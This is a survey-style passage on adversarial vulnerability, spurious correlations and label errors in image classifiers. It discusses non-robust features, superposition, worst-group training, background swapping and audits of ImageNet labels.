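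Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. Under that definition, every dataset has non-robust features, because anyone can construct one from a robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one by adding a useless, fragile quantity to a useful, robust one. Suppose an outline score is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the added quantity is close to 0 in ordinary pictures but an attacker can move it by 2. The sum predicts the label and an attacker can flip its sign, so it counts as a non-robust feature, even though the attacker never changes the outline score.

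Ilyas and colleagues concede this weakness in the definition but argue that their experiment rules out such features as the explanation. If they were, a perturbation would change only the useless part, so a network trained on fixed targets would connect the outline with the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures. The experiment is therefore better evidence than one would expect from the definition alone.

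Nakkiran also points out that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker could perturb the training pictures but keep their correct labels. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on these pictures should give shifted labels to 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, for example by labelling cats as birds.

### How many attacks exploit a fault?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit faults in the attacked network. They compared each attacked network with four others that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. They assumed that such networks learn largely the same predictive features but have different faults. If the four others also respond to a perturbed image of a dog as they would to a cat, the perturbation has probably changed a feature of the data. If their responses don't change, it has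 probably exploited a fault in the attacked network.

The researchers average the four networks' probabilities and measure how far the perturbation moves this average. They divide that distance by the typical distance between the averages for ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means the networks respond as if the dog had been replaced with an ordinary cat, and a score near 0 means their probabilities barely change.

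The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that scored below 0.1. These attacks probably exploit faults. The table covers three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. One was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Dashes mark sizes for which the paper gives no figure.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
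|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

The smallest attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploited faults, while nearly all attacks of size 8/255 changed features that the other networks also used. The high percentages for the adversarially trained network do not mean that adversarial training creates faults, because far fewer attacks of the same sizes succeeded against that network.

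The perturbation needed to change a data feature had an average length of 0.38 after either ordinary training or SAM, but 1.61 after adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove faults without making the learned features more robust, which is evidence that faults and non-robust features are distinct weaknesses.

The researchers checked their interpretation by slightly cropping, rotating, flipping or recolouring perturbed pictures, as they had during training. A predictive feature should survive these changes, since training rewards a network for recognising it despite them. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time, but those from an attack like Nakkiran's kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the original label for 85.7% of them.

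The threshold of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think features and faults probably form a continuum. Their measure could also misclassify a fault as a feature if all five networks shared it because of their common design.

### Can training pictures contain only robust features?

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures instead of changing the training method. They recorded the numbers that an adversarially trained network computed from a picture just before assigning a label. They then changed the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network computed nearly the same numbers from it, and gave the altered picture the first picture's label. Any feature that the network did not use should still come from the unrelated picture, so it should not help predict the label.

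A network trained in the ordinary way on these "robust" pictures partly withstood attacks on ordinary pictures. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that the training pictures affect vulnerability even if the network and the training method stay the same.

The protection was weak. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network trained on "robust" pictures kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. At 3/255, an ordinary network kept 3.7% and an adversarially trained one kept 83.2%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found little protection when they used AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. One of their networks kept 12.4% accuracy at 4/255.

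Li and colleagues conclude that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the "robust" pictures still contained non-robust features. By their measure, over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on these pictures changed data features rather than exploiting faults. They also used this network to build another set of pictures, which looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one.

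Robust and non-robust features may be hard to separate because they respond to parts of the same pattern. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this by training networks on perturbed pictures with fixed targets, which should teach them only useful non-robust features. They then evaluated the networks on pictures built to contain only robust features. If the non-robust features responded to unrelated artefacts, the networks should have scored below chance, because the robust features they had learned pointed to the wrong labels.

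They scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10%) and 22% to 24% on nine ImageNet classes (chance is 11%). Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The CIFAR-10 scores are too close to chance to show much, but the ImageNet result is clearer. Crawford and colleagues' later results suggest that the test pictures may also have contained some non-robust features.

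### Learning without labels

Li and colleagues object more broadly that a feature is "real" only if it is useful under several methods of learning, not just when a network learns from labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching a network's output. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels; by matching altered copies of the same picture, as in SimCLR; by filling in hidden patches; and by removing noise, as in a diffusion model. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's output to predict the labels.

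Their measure, *relative usefulness*, is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy after the same kind of training on ordinary pictures. The lowest value across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For learning with labels, the values based on figures from Ilyas and colleagues were almost equal, at 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

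This difference is real, but the test seems biased against non-robust features. A picture in the non-robust version looks mostly like the picture it was made from, which is unrelated to its label. Representing that visible picture helps a network fill in hidden patches much more than representing the faint pattern added to it. The low score shows that these methods tend not to pick up the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the pattern predicts the label in ordinary photographs, as the definition by Ilyas and colleagues requires.

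Li and colleagues' result about attacks is more persuasive. Perturbations transferred well between three network designs all trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The training method therefore appears to matter more than the design, and Ilyas and colleagues' suggestion that any two models would probably learn similar non-robust features now seems too broad.

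### Features that share too little space

A network could also be fragile because of how it represents its features. Each layer computes a list of n numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the n-dimensional space of such lists. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, a network represents more than n features by using directions that are not all at right angles. This usually works because only a few features are active in any one picture.

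If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum runs over the other features and v_i · v_j measures the overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 features unrelated to cats each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. A perturbation that raises each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Small signals add up here just as they did in the pixel average. The difference is that none of these signals predicts "cat" in the data, and they affect the label only because of how the network has packed its features together.

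Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in ResNet-18 only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. Reconstruction errors were smaller for adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary pictures did. Both results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet-18 to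 test whether its vulnerability changed too.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism in small networks whose feature overlaps they could control. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each size succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

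Results from the same networks suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations led the networks to arrange the features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. An attack that turns "truck" into "car" also changes the scores of other classes, and the overlaps in the final layer should predict these side effects. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with vision transformers on CIFAR-10. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when they compressed the final layer to two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network also classified only 58.7% of images correctly.

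Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without deliberate squeezing. So these overlaps can matter in a network with plenty of dimensions, but they explain little about attacks on a network that keeps its ten classes well apart. Overlaps in earlier layers may matter more, but the researchers have only preliminary results on them.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the network giving up predictive but fragile features. Under the superposition account, the network would instead lose accuracy because it has to separate its features more widely, which leaves room for fewer of them. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how it overlaps with other features.

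The experiment with apparently mislabelled pictures is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful parts of the network, but they do not test this. The new network starts with random weights and has no such parts yet, so it is unclear how it would learn to recognise ordinary cats from these combinations. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability that can exist alongside others, which fits the evidence better than treating it as the main cause.

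### Which claims survive?

Crawford and colleagues replicated the central result of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, obtaining 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With perturbations of Nakkiran's kind, they obtained only 11.3% and 7.8%. Ordinary attacks therefore change patterns that predict the label, and networks can learn these patterns even when the visible objects suggest the wrong label.

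The 43.7% accuracy shows what a network can achieve when its training pictures make non-robust features useful and robust ones misleading. It does not measure how much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy depends on non-robust features, because in ordinary pictures both kinds of feature indicate the same label, and a network that lost one kind might do nearly as well with the other. The 87.8% accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 suggests that the more robust features are enough for most pictures.

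A non-robust feature can be a real feature of the data and still be spurious. A faint pattern that predicts "cat" in one collection of pictures may be a fragment of whisker, which would also help with photographs from another source. It may instead be a trace of how someone gathered or stored the pictures, which probably would not help. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because they tested their networks on pictures from the same collection as the training pictures.

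## How can reliance on an unwanted feature be found and reduced?

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs. In 950, the animal has its usual background, with dogs on lawns and cats indoors, and in the other 50 the pairing is reversed. A classifier that uses only the background gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, even though it cannot tell a cat from a dog.

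Splitting the pictures by both label and background shows the problem. Accuracy is 100% for dogs on lawns and cats indoors, and 0% for dogs indoors and cats on lawns. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue, which here is 0%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to measure how much a classifier relies on the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on each background, so the combinations that are rare in training have enough pictures for a reliable score.

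A pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The average weights each group by its share of the training pictures. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of these, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by just over one percentage point.

### Finding a cue that nobody has named

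Researchers can calculate worst-group accuracy only for cues that someone has labelled, and they can suppress only cues they think to remove. Other methods can reveal unexpected cues.

A heat map colours each part of a picture by its influence on the label. Some methods calculate how much the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others, such as LIME, hide parts of the picture and measure how the score changes. Heat maps work well for a cue with a definite location, such as the photographer's tag on the horse pictures. But *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) points out that heat maps explain one picture at a time, are often noisy, and leave a person to work out what the highlighted region means. Compression traces cover the whole picture, so a heat map would not identify them.

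Some remedies also use such maps to locate the object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) warn in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that this is unreliable when object and background are strongly correlated, because the maps then often highlight the background.

Another approach starts from a label instead of a picture. Researchers search for features that strongly activate the label on their own, then judge whether each one belongs to the object or only accompanies it. Flowers, for example, accompany the butterfly in most of ImageNet's butterfly pictures. Salient ImageNet, by Singla and Feizi, applies this approach to ImageNet classes. Hard ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet in which objects and backgrounds are strongly correlated.

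Janouskova and colleagues tested two networks on images cropped around the object. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, cropping barely changed the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network (82.4% to 82.2%), but lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a caption-trained network, from 82.1% to 77.2%. On Hard ImageNet, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.4% and SigLIP2's from 74.4% to 57.3%. The researchers blame their detector for these poor results, so some of the loss probably comes from cropping to the wrong object.

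If a company provides only a classifier's output probabilities, an outsider cannot inspect its features. UNBOX searches for cues using these probabilities alone:

1. An image generator makes a picture from a short description.
2. The classifier returns its probability for the label under study.
3. A language model revises the description, making large changes if the probability is low and small ones if it is high.
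4. The program repeats this up to 1,000 times. It also tests single words from the best descriptions as prompts of their own, and keeps those that score highest.

In ResNet-50, water, waves and sea animals could activate "snorkel" even when no snorkel was present. In a vision transformer, general typing scenes activated "space bar", whether or not the key was visible. On Waterbirds, the method found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

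Carnemolla and colleagues then used these words to sort the training pictures into groups and trained a new classifier for the worst group. This repair needed the training pictures, although finding the words had not. The new classifier's worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 89.9% using the true group labels and 62.6% for ordinary training.

The method has trouble with cues that are hard to put into words, such as the fine foliage texture behind howler monkeys. The image generator can also add things the prompt didn't mention. A picture made from the word "water" may contain a swimmer with a snorkel, so a high score doesn't prove that water alone is enough. The researchers tested only openly available networks, treating them as closed. Each step took about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full search for one label could take about four hours.

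### Training for the worst group

Once developers know the cue, they can change what training rewards. Instead of the average loss over all pictures, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g E_g[L(θ; x, y)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E_g is the average over the pictures x and labels y in group g. Adversarial training also minimises a worst case, but over changes to the pixels instead of groups.

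Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on the common group and 2.0 on the rare one, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.5. If the rare group is 5% of the data, ordinary training favors the first classifier because it minimizes average loss, which is 0.195 for the first and 0.405 for the second. Worst-group training favors the second because it minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2.0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

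The training program gives each group an importance q_g. After each picture, it raises q_g for that picture's group by an amount that depends on the loss, then rescales all the values so they still add up to 1. It then changes the network's weights in proportion to q_g, so groups with high losses gradually gain more influence.

This did not work well with the usual training settings, as the results for Waterbirds show (in per cent).

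| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Worst-group | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Worst-group, strong penalty and group-size correction | 93.7 | 90.5 |

A large network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, which leaves the formula little to correct, even though the network still fails on new pictures from the rare group. The penalty prevents complete memorisation, so the network can no longer fit every group almost perfectly. Ordinary training then fits the rare group poorly, while worst-group training keeps that group's loss down. The correction adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because small groups are easier to overfit.

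After more tuning of both methods, worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Drawing training pictures from each group equally often achieved much of the gain without the special formula, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group and 95.1% on average.

Groups can help even when they match the cue only approximately. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, networks use gender to predict blond hair because few of the men are blond. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% after ordinary training. Choosing the lipstick labels still required someone to suspect a cue related to gender.

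### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a network recognises the birds in photos but misclassifies them because it gives the background too much weight, changing the last layer may be enough. It needs new features if it fails because it never learned to recognise the birds.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then replaced only its last layer, training the new one on a small set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as with worst-group training, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

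They also tested ordinary networks on birds against plain grey, without changing the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training pictures | Birds on land or water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

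The network in the third row was trained without any pictures in which the background was misleading. It failed on most pictures in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such pictures. The networks' scores for a whole picture were also close to the sum of their scores for the bird and the background. The features for recognising the bird had therefore already been learned, but they had too little weight when the background was misleading.

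The last row shows a different problem, because that network was trained on images without backgrounds and its accuracy still fell by 20 points when backgrounds appeared. To learn to ignore backgrounds, a network seems to need some training on ones that vary independently of the label.

All these networks had trained on ImageNet first, so they may have learned to recognise birds before seeing the misleading backgrounds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on paired pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks again relied on it completely, but a new last layer could still classify the harder picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing. With photographs of cars and trucks, this worked well only if the digit had not matched the label in at least a few training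 pictures. So a network can fail to learn the intended feature, but this seems to require more extreme conditions than those that make it give wrong answers.

Retraining the last layer was less effective against texture bias. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on that dataset. Retraining also reduced its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%.

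### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Worst-group training and last-layer retraining both need examples that break the correlation. A developer may have none, for instance if every photograph of a certain animal was taken in one place. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) create the missing examples.

One method, applied to Waterbirds, starts with 287 pictures, about 5% of the training set, in which coarse square patches are marked as bird or background. A small network learns from these to separate bird from background in all the other pictures. Another network fills the hole where each bird was, and the program pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, varying their size, position and angle. The final classifier trains on these new combinations. Once trained, it doesn't need the bird to be separated from the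 background.

The researchers trained each method once with the usual rare combinations and once without any. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | With rare combinations | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary training with heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Worst-group training | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |

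Background swapping gave a worst-group accuracy more than two points higher than last-layer retraining when the training data included the rare combinations, and 92.2% when it didn't. Last-layer retraining collapsed without those combinations, which is consistent with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues. Their network could learn about birds from data that lacked the rare combinations, but they still needed a balanced set to find the right last-layer weights.

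The 82.2% for worst-group training is also well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled pictures, which probably explains some of the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field use group labels for tuning, even those that don't use them in training.

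Augmentation can make networks less sensitive to camera traces, but Roder and Schweighofer suspect that heavy augmentation strengthened the classifier's reliance on backgrounds. They did not test this explanation. The augmentation blended pictures, pasted pieces of one picture into another and changed colours.

The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little, since filling the hole with the picture's average colour worked almost as well as using a network. Accuracy dropped much more when the markings covered too little of the bird, probably because parts of the bird stayed in the background and appeared behind birds with the other label.

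Background swapping may seem more effective on Waterbirds than it would be elsewhere, because the test pictures are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The study's other two datasets, of dogs and vehicles, consist of synthetic images. The method also cannot correct reliance on fur texture or any other feature that stays with the object when the background changes.

### When removing one cue exposes another

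According to Alavi (2026) in *Peel, Don't Whack*, Li and others documented in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that making a classifier rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another. Alavi analyses a simple linear model in which reliance on the other shortcut seems to increase even though its weight stays the same.

The log-odds weights from the dog-and-cat example show how to find and reduce reliance on an unwanted feature. Shape still has a weight of 2.20 and background 1.39, but the third cue is now a photographer's tag that is right 96% of the time, which gives it a weight of 3.18. The table gives the total score for pictures in which shape points to the correct label. A positive total means the classifier is right.

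| Picture | All three cues | Background removed | Tag removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag misleads, background helps | +0.41 | −0.98 | +3.58 |
| Tag and background both mislead | −2.37 | −0.98 | +0.81 |

Making the classifier ignore the background causes it to mislabel the pictures in the first row, which it had labeled correctly because shape and background together outweighed the misleading tag. To someone testing only the tag, the classifier would seem to have become more dependent on it, though the tag's weight is still 3.18. The score for the worst combination improves from −2.37 to −0.98, but the answer is still wrong. Removing the tag instead makes both rows correct, even though the classifier still uses the background.

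In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, and developers can stop once the intended cue outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. Alavi reports that deep networks showed the same pattern on synthetic and real pictures, including pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues. Real networks may also learn new features during a repair, a possibility the linear model leaves out. For example, the network trained on stylised pictures lost its frequency shortcut for zebras but gained one for Siamese cats.

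*MiMu* (2025) tries to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, but leaves open how the shortcuts affect one another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation can confirm only that a classifier avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. It also found that researchers rarely compare their remedies with similar ones.

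Automatic editing can also introduce wrong labels. For example, a program meant to replace a dog's background might turn the dog into a cat and keep the label "dog". In Alavi's simulation with otherwise perfect data, one such mistake among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the classifier had fitted it. A penalty on large weights made the classifier more tolerant of such mistakes, and Alavi also recommends checking a sample of the edits by hand.

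No method can identify the unwanted cue from the training pictures and labels alone. Alavi explains that two different accounts of what causes the label can fit the same training data but imply that different features will stay reliable. A person therefore has to supply the missing information, such as group labels, a balanced dataset, or a rule that replacing the background must not change the answer.

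### Keeping the context

Most of these remedies aim to suppress the background. Janouskova and colleagues argue that this discards useful evidence. They cite an experiment by Taesiri and others in which one classifier was given only the objects from ImageNet pictures and another was given only the backgrounds. The background classifier correctly labeled nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong.

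They propose handling object and context separately. A detector finds possible objects without knowing the labels and gives each a score for how much it looks like an object. The classifier then labels each crop and, separately, the whole picture. The program picks the crop with the highest value of wp, where w is the detector's score and p is the classifier's confidence. It uses that crop's label if

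wp > w₁p_full,

where w₁ is the highest detector score in the picture and p_full is the confidence for the whole picture. Otherwise, it uses the whole picture's label.

The table gives ConvNeXt's accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with controlled changes of background, angle and rotation. For the fungi, the researchers trained the network further on the collection and trained a separate version on the crops.

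| Pictures | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Fungi species | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 |

Context can be worth keeping for fungi, since many species grow only in particular surroundings. Cropping removed this context and lowered accuracy, though the detector also had more trouble locating fungi. On the two difficult collections, the combined method kept most of the benefit of cropping.

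Removing a misleading background accounts for only part of that benefit. Cropping to the centre of each picture, without looking for an object, raised accuracy on ObjectNet to 37.5%, so most of the gain there may come from enlarging the object. The same crop reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A, where finding the object evidently mattered more. Janouskova and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the improvement on ordinary pictures may come from combining two predictions, which often improves accuracy whatever the predictions are based on.

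The combined method is less robust when the background is systematically misleading. On Spawrious, a synthetic dataset in which dog breeds' usual backgrounds change between training and testing, a ResNet-50 scored 80.9% on whole pictures, 96.4% on crops and 91.9% with the combined method. The program can still choose a confident wrong answer based on the background, because it compares only confidence and detector scores, which don't show whether the context has become unreliable.

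## How dependable are human labels as the standard of correctness?

A classifier's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels in the test set, so any mismatch counts as an error. A biopsy or laboratory test can often check the label of a medical image, but the label of a photograph from the internet usually records only what someone saw in it. Audits since 2020 have found that about 6% to 16% of the labels in ImageNet's main test set are wrong, and that many more name only one of several objects in the image. Strong classifiers now make so few errors that bad labels account for a large share of them.

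### Confirming one proposed label

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators obtained the labels. They chose classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and entered each class name and its synonyms into several search engines. If a search for "whippet" returned a picture, "whippet" became its proposed label. Paid workers then read a description of the class, looked at a grid of these pictures, and selected the ones that contained a whippet. The creators kept the pictures that a clear majority had selected.

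The workers never chose between labels and didn't know what the other classes were. They were also told to ignore other objects. A picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse could therefore get any of four labels, depending on which search had found it. Breed labels can be wrong for a different reason. ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier, and a non-expert asked whether a small terrier is a Norfolk terrier will probably say yes.

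Tsipras and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 pictures, ten from each class. They collected other plausible labels from ten networks and asked workers the original yes-or-no question about each label. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's label. New workers then saw the most popular labels side by side and chose one for each object and one for the main object. These workers settled on far fewer labels, so how the question was asked had caused much of the confusion.

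In this test, 2,156 pictures contained objects from more than one class. For 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label.

Networks can learn biases from the way ImageNet's pictures were collected and labelled. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues point out that over 75% of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time. The networks were evidently using something that predicts which search a picture came from. This could be something sensible, such as how much of the computer is in view, or a spurious feature that no test with the same labels could expose.

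### What the audits found

Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use as its test set. They used six networks to generate candidate labels, and kept the original label wherever all six networks' predictions matched it. Five people examined each of the other 24,889 pictures, seeing up to eight candidate labels at once. This produced one or more labels for 46,837 pictures and none for the other 3,163.

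The original label was among the new human labels for 90.0% of the 46,837 pictures. Two networks scored 90.5% on the same pictures, slightly better than the original labels. The audit would have missed any error that all six networks shared with the original label.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 pictures for which a ResNet-50 gave another label a much higher probability than the given one. Five people then checked each picture. The researchers counted 2,916 labels as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. But for 597 of these, most reviewers said that both labels applied, so the given label was incomplete rather than wrong. Only 1,428 had a clear replacement. The true number may still be higher than 2,916, because nobody checked the pictures that the algorithm had not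 flagged.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images from scratch with seven annotators they had trained. The annotators studied related classes together, wrote a working definition of each, and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. They could consult suggestions from several models and a database of wildlife photographs identified by experts. The study found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

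One correction was to a photograph of a sidewinder that had been labeled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, and the researchers confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

| Audit | Pictures with several labels | Original labels counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 22% of 10,000 | – |
| Beyer and colleagues | 15% | 16% |
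| Northcutt and colleagues | – | at least 6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33% | 12% |

The 16% includes the pictures for which Beyer and colleagues' raters accepted no label. The share of pictures with several labels depends on how closely people look. Volkov and colleagues first asked for a label for every visible object, but dropped this rule because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from their surroundings.

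The audits also disagree about individual pictures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two audits that cover the whole validation set and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the pictures. Given the rate of label errors in each audit, the two can overlap on errors in only about 6% of the pictures, so the older audit confirms little more than half of the errors that the newer one found.

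Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 ImageNet validation pictures are exact copies of training pictures, and that each has a different label in the training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that ImageNet's creators had removed duplicates only within each class. Vasudevan and colleagues could check 331 of the training labels, and 219 of those were acceptable answers for the picture.

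### How many counted errors are real mistakes?

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the errors of a large vision transformer that scored 89.5% on ImageNet. On a subset of about 20,000 pictures for which experts had already approved additional labels, the model made 676 apparent errors. Five reviewers examined all 676, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and judged 378 to be real mistakes. In the other 298, the model's answer was acceptable or unclear, or the original label was wrong. For example, the model classified a picture of an unbaked bagel as "bagel", but the picture's label was "dough".

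They called 155 of the real mistakes "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labeled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". In 64% of the real mistakes, the network had confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% involved an object from outside ImageNet's classes, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster.

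The reviewers attributed 13.8% of the real mistakes, or about 52, to spurious correlations. In one case, the network answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The reviewers judged the causes by looking at the pictures and did not alter them to see whether the network's answer changed, so the figure is an informed guess about what the network used.

This kind of review can only raise a network's score, because the reviewers look only at answers marked wrong and miss those that match a wrong label in the test set. Volkov and colleagues' new labels avoid this problem because they cover every picture. Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. The new labels accept any of several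 objects, so EVA-02 must have gained credit on some pictures and lost nearly as much on others, where its answer had matched a wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues had also found that larger networks reproduce wrong labels more than smaller ones do.

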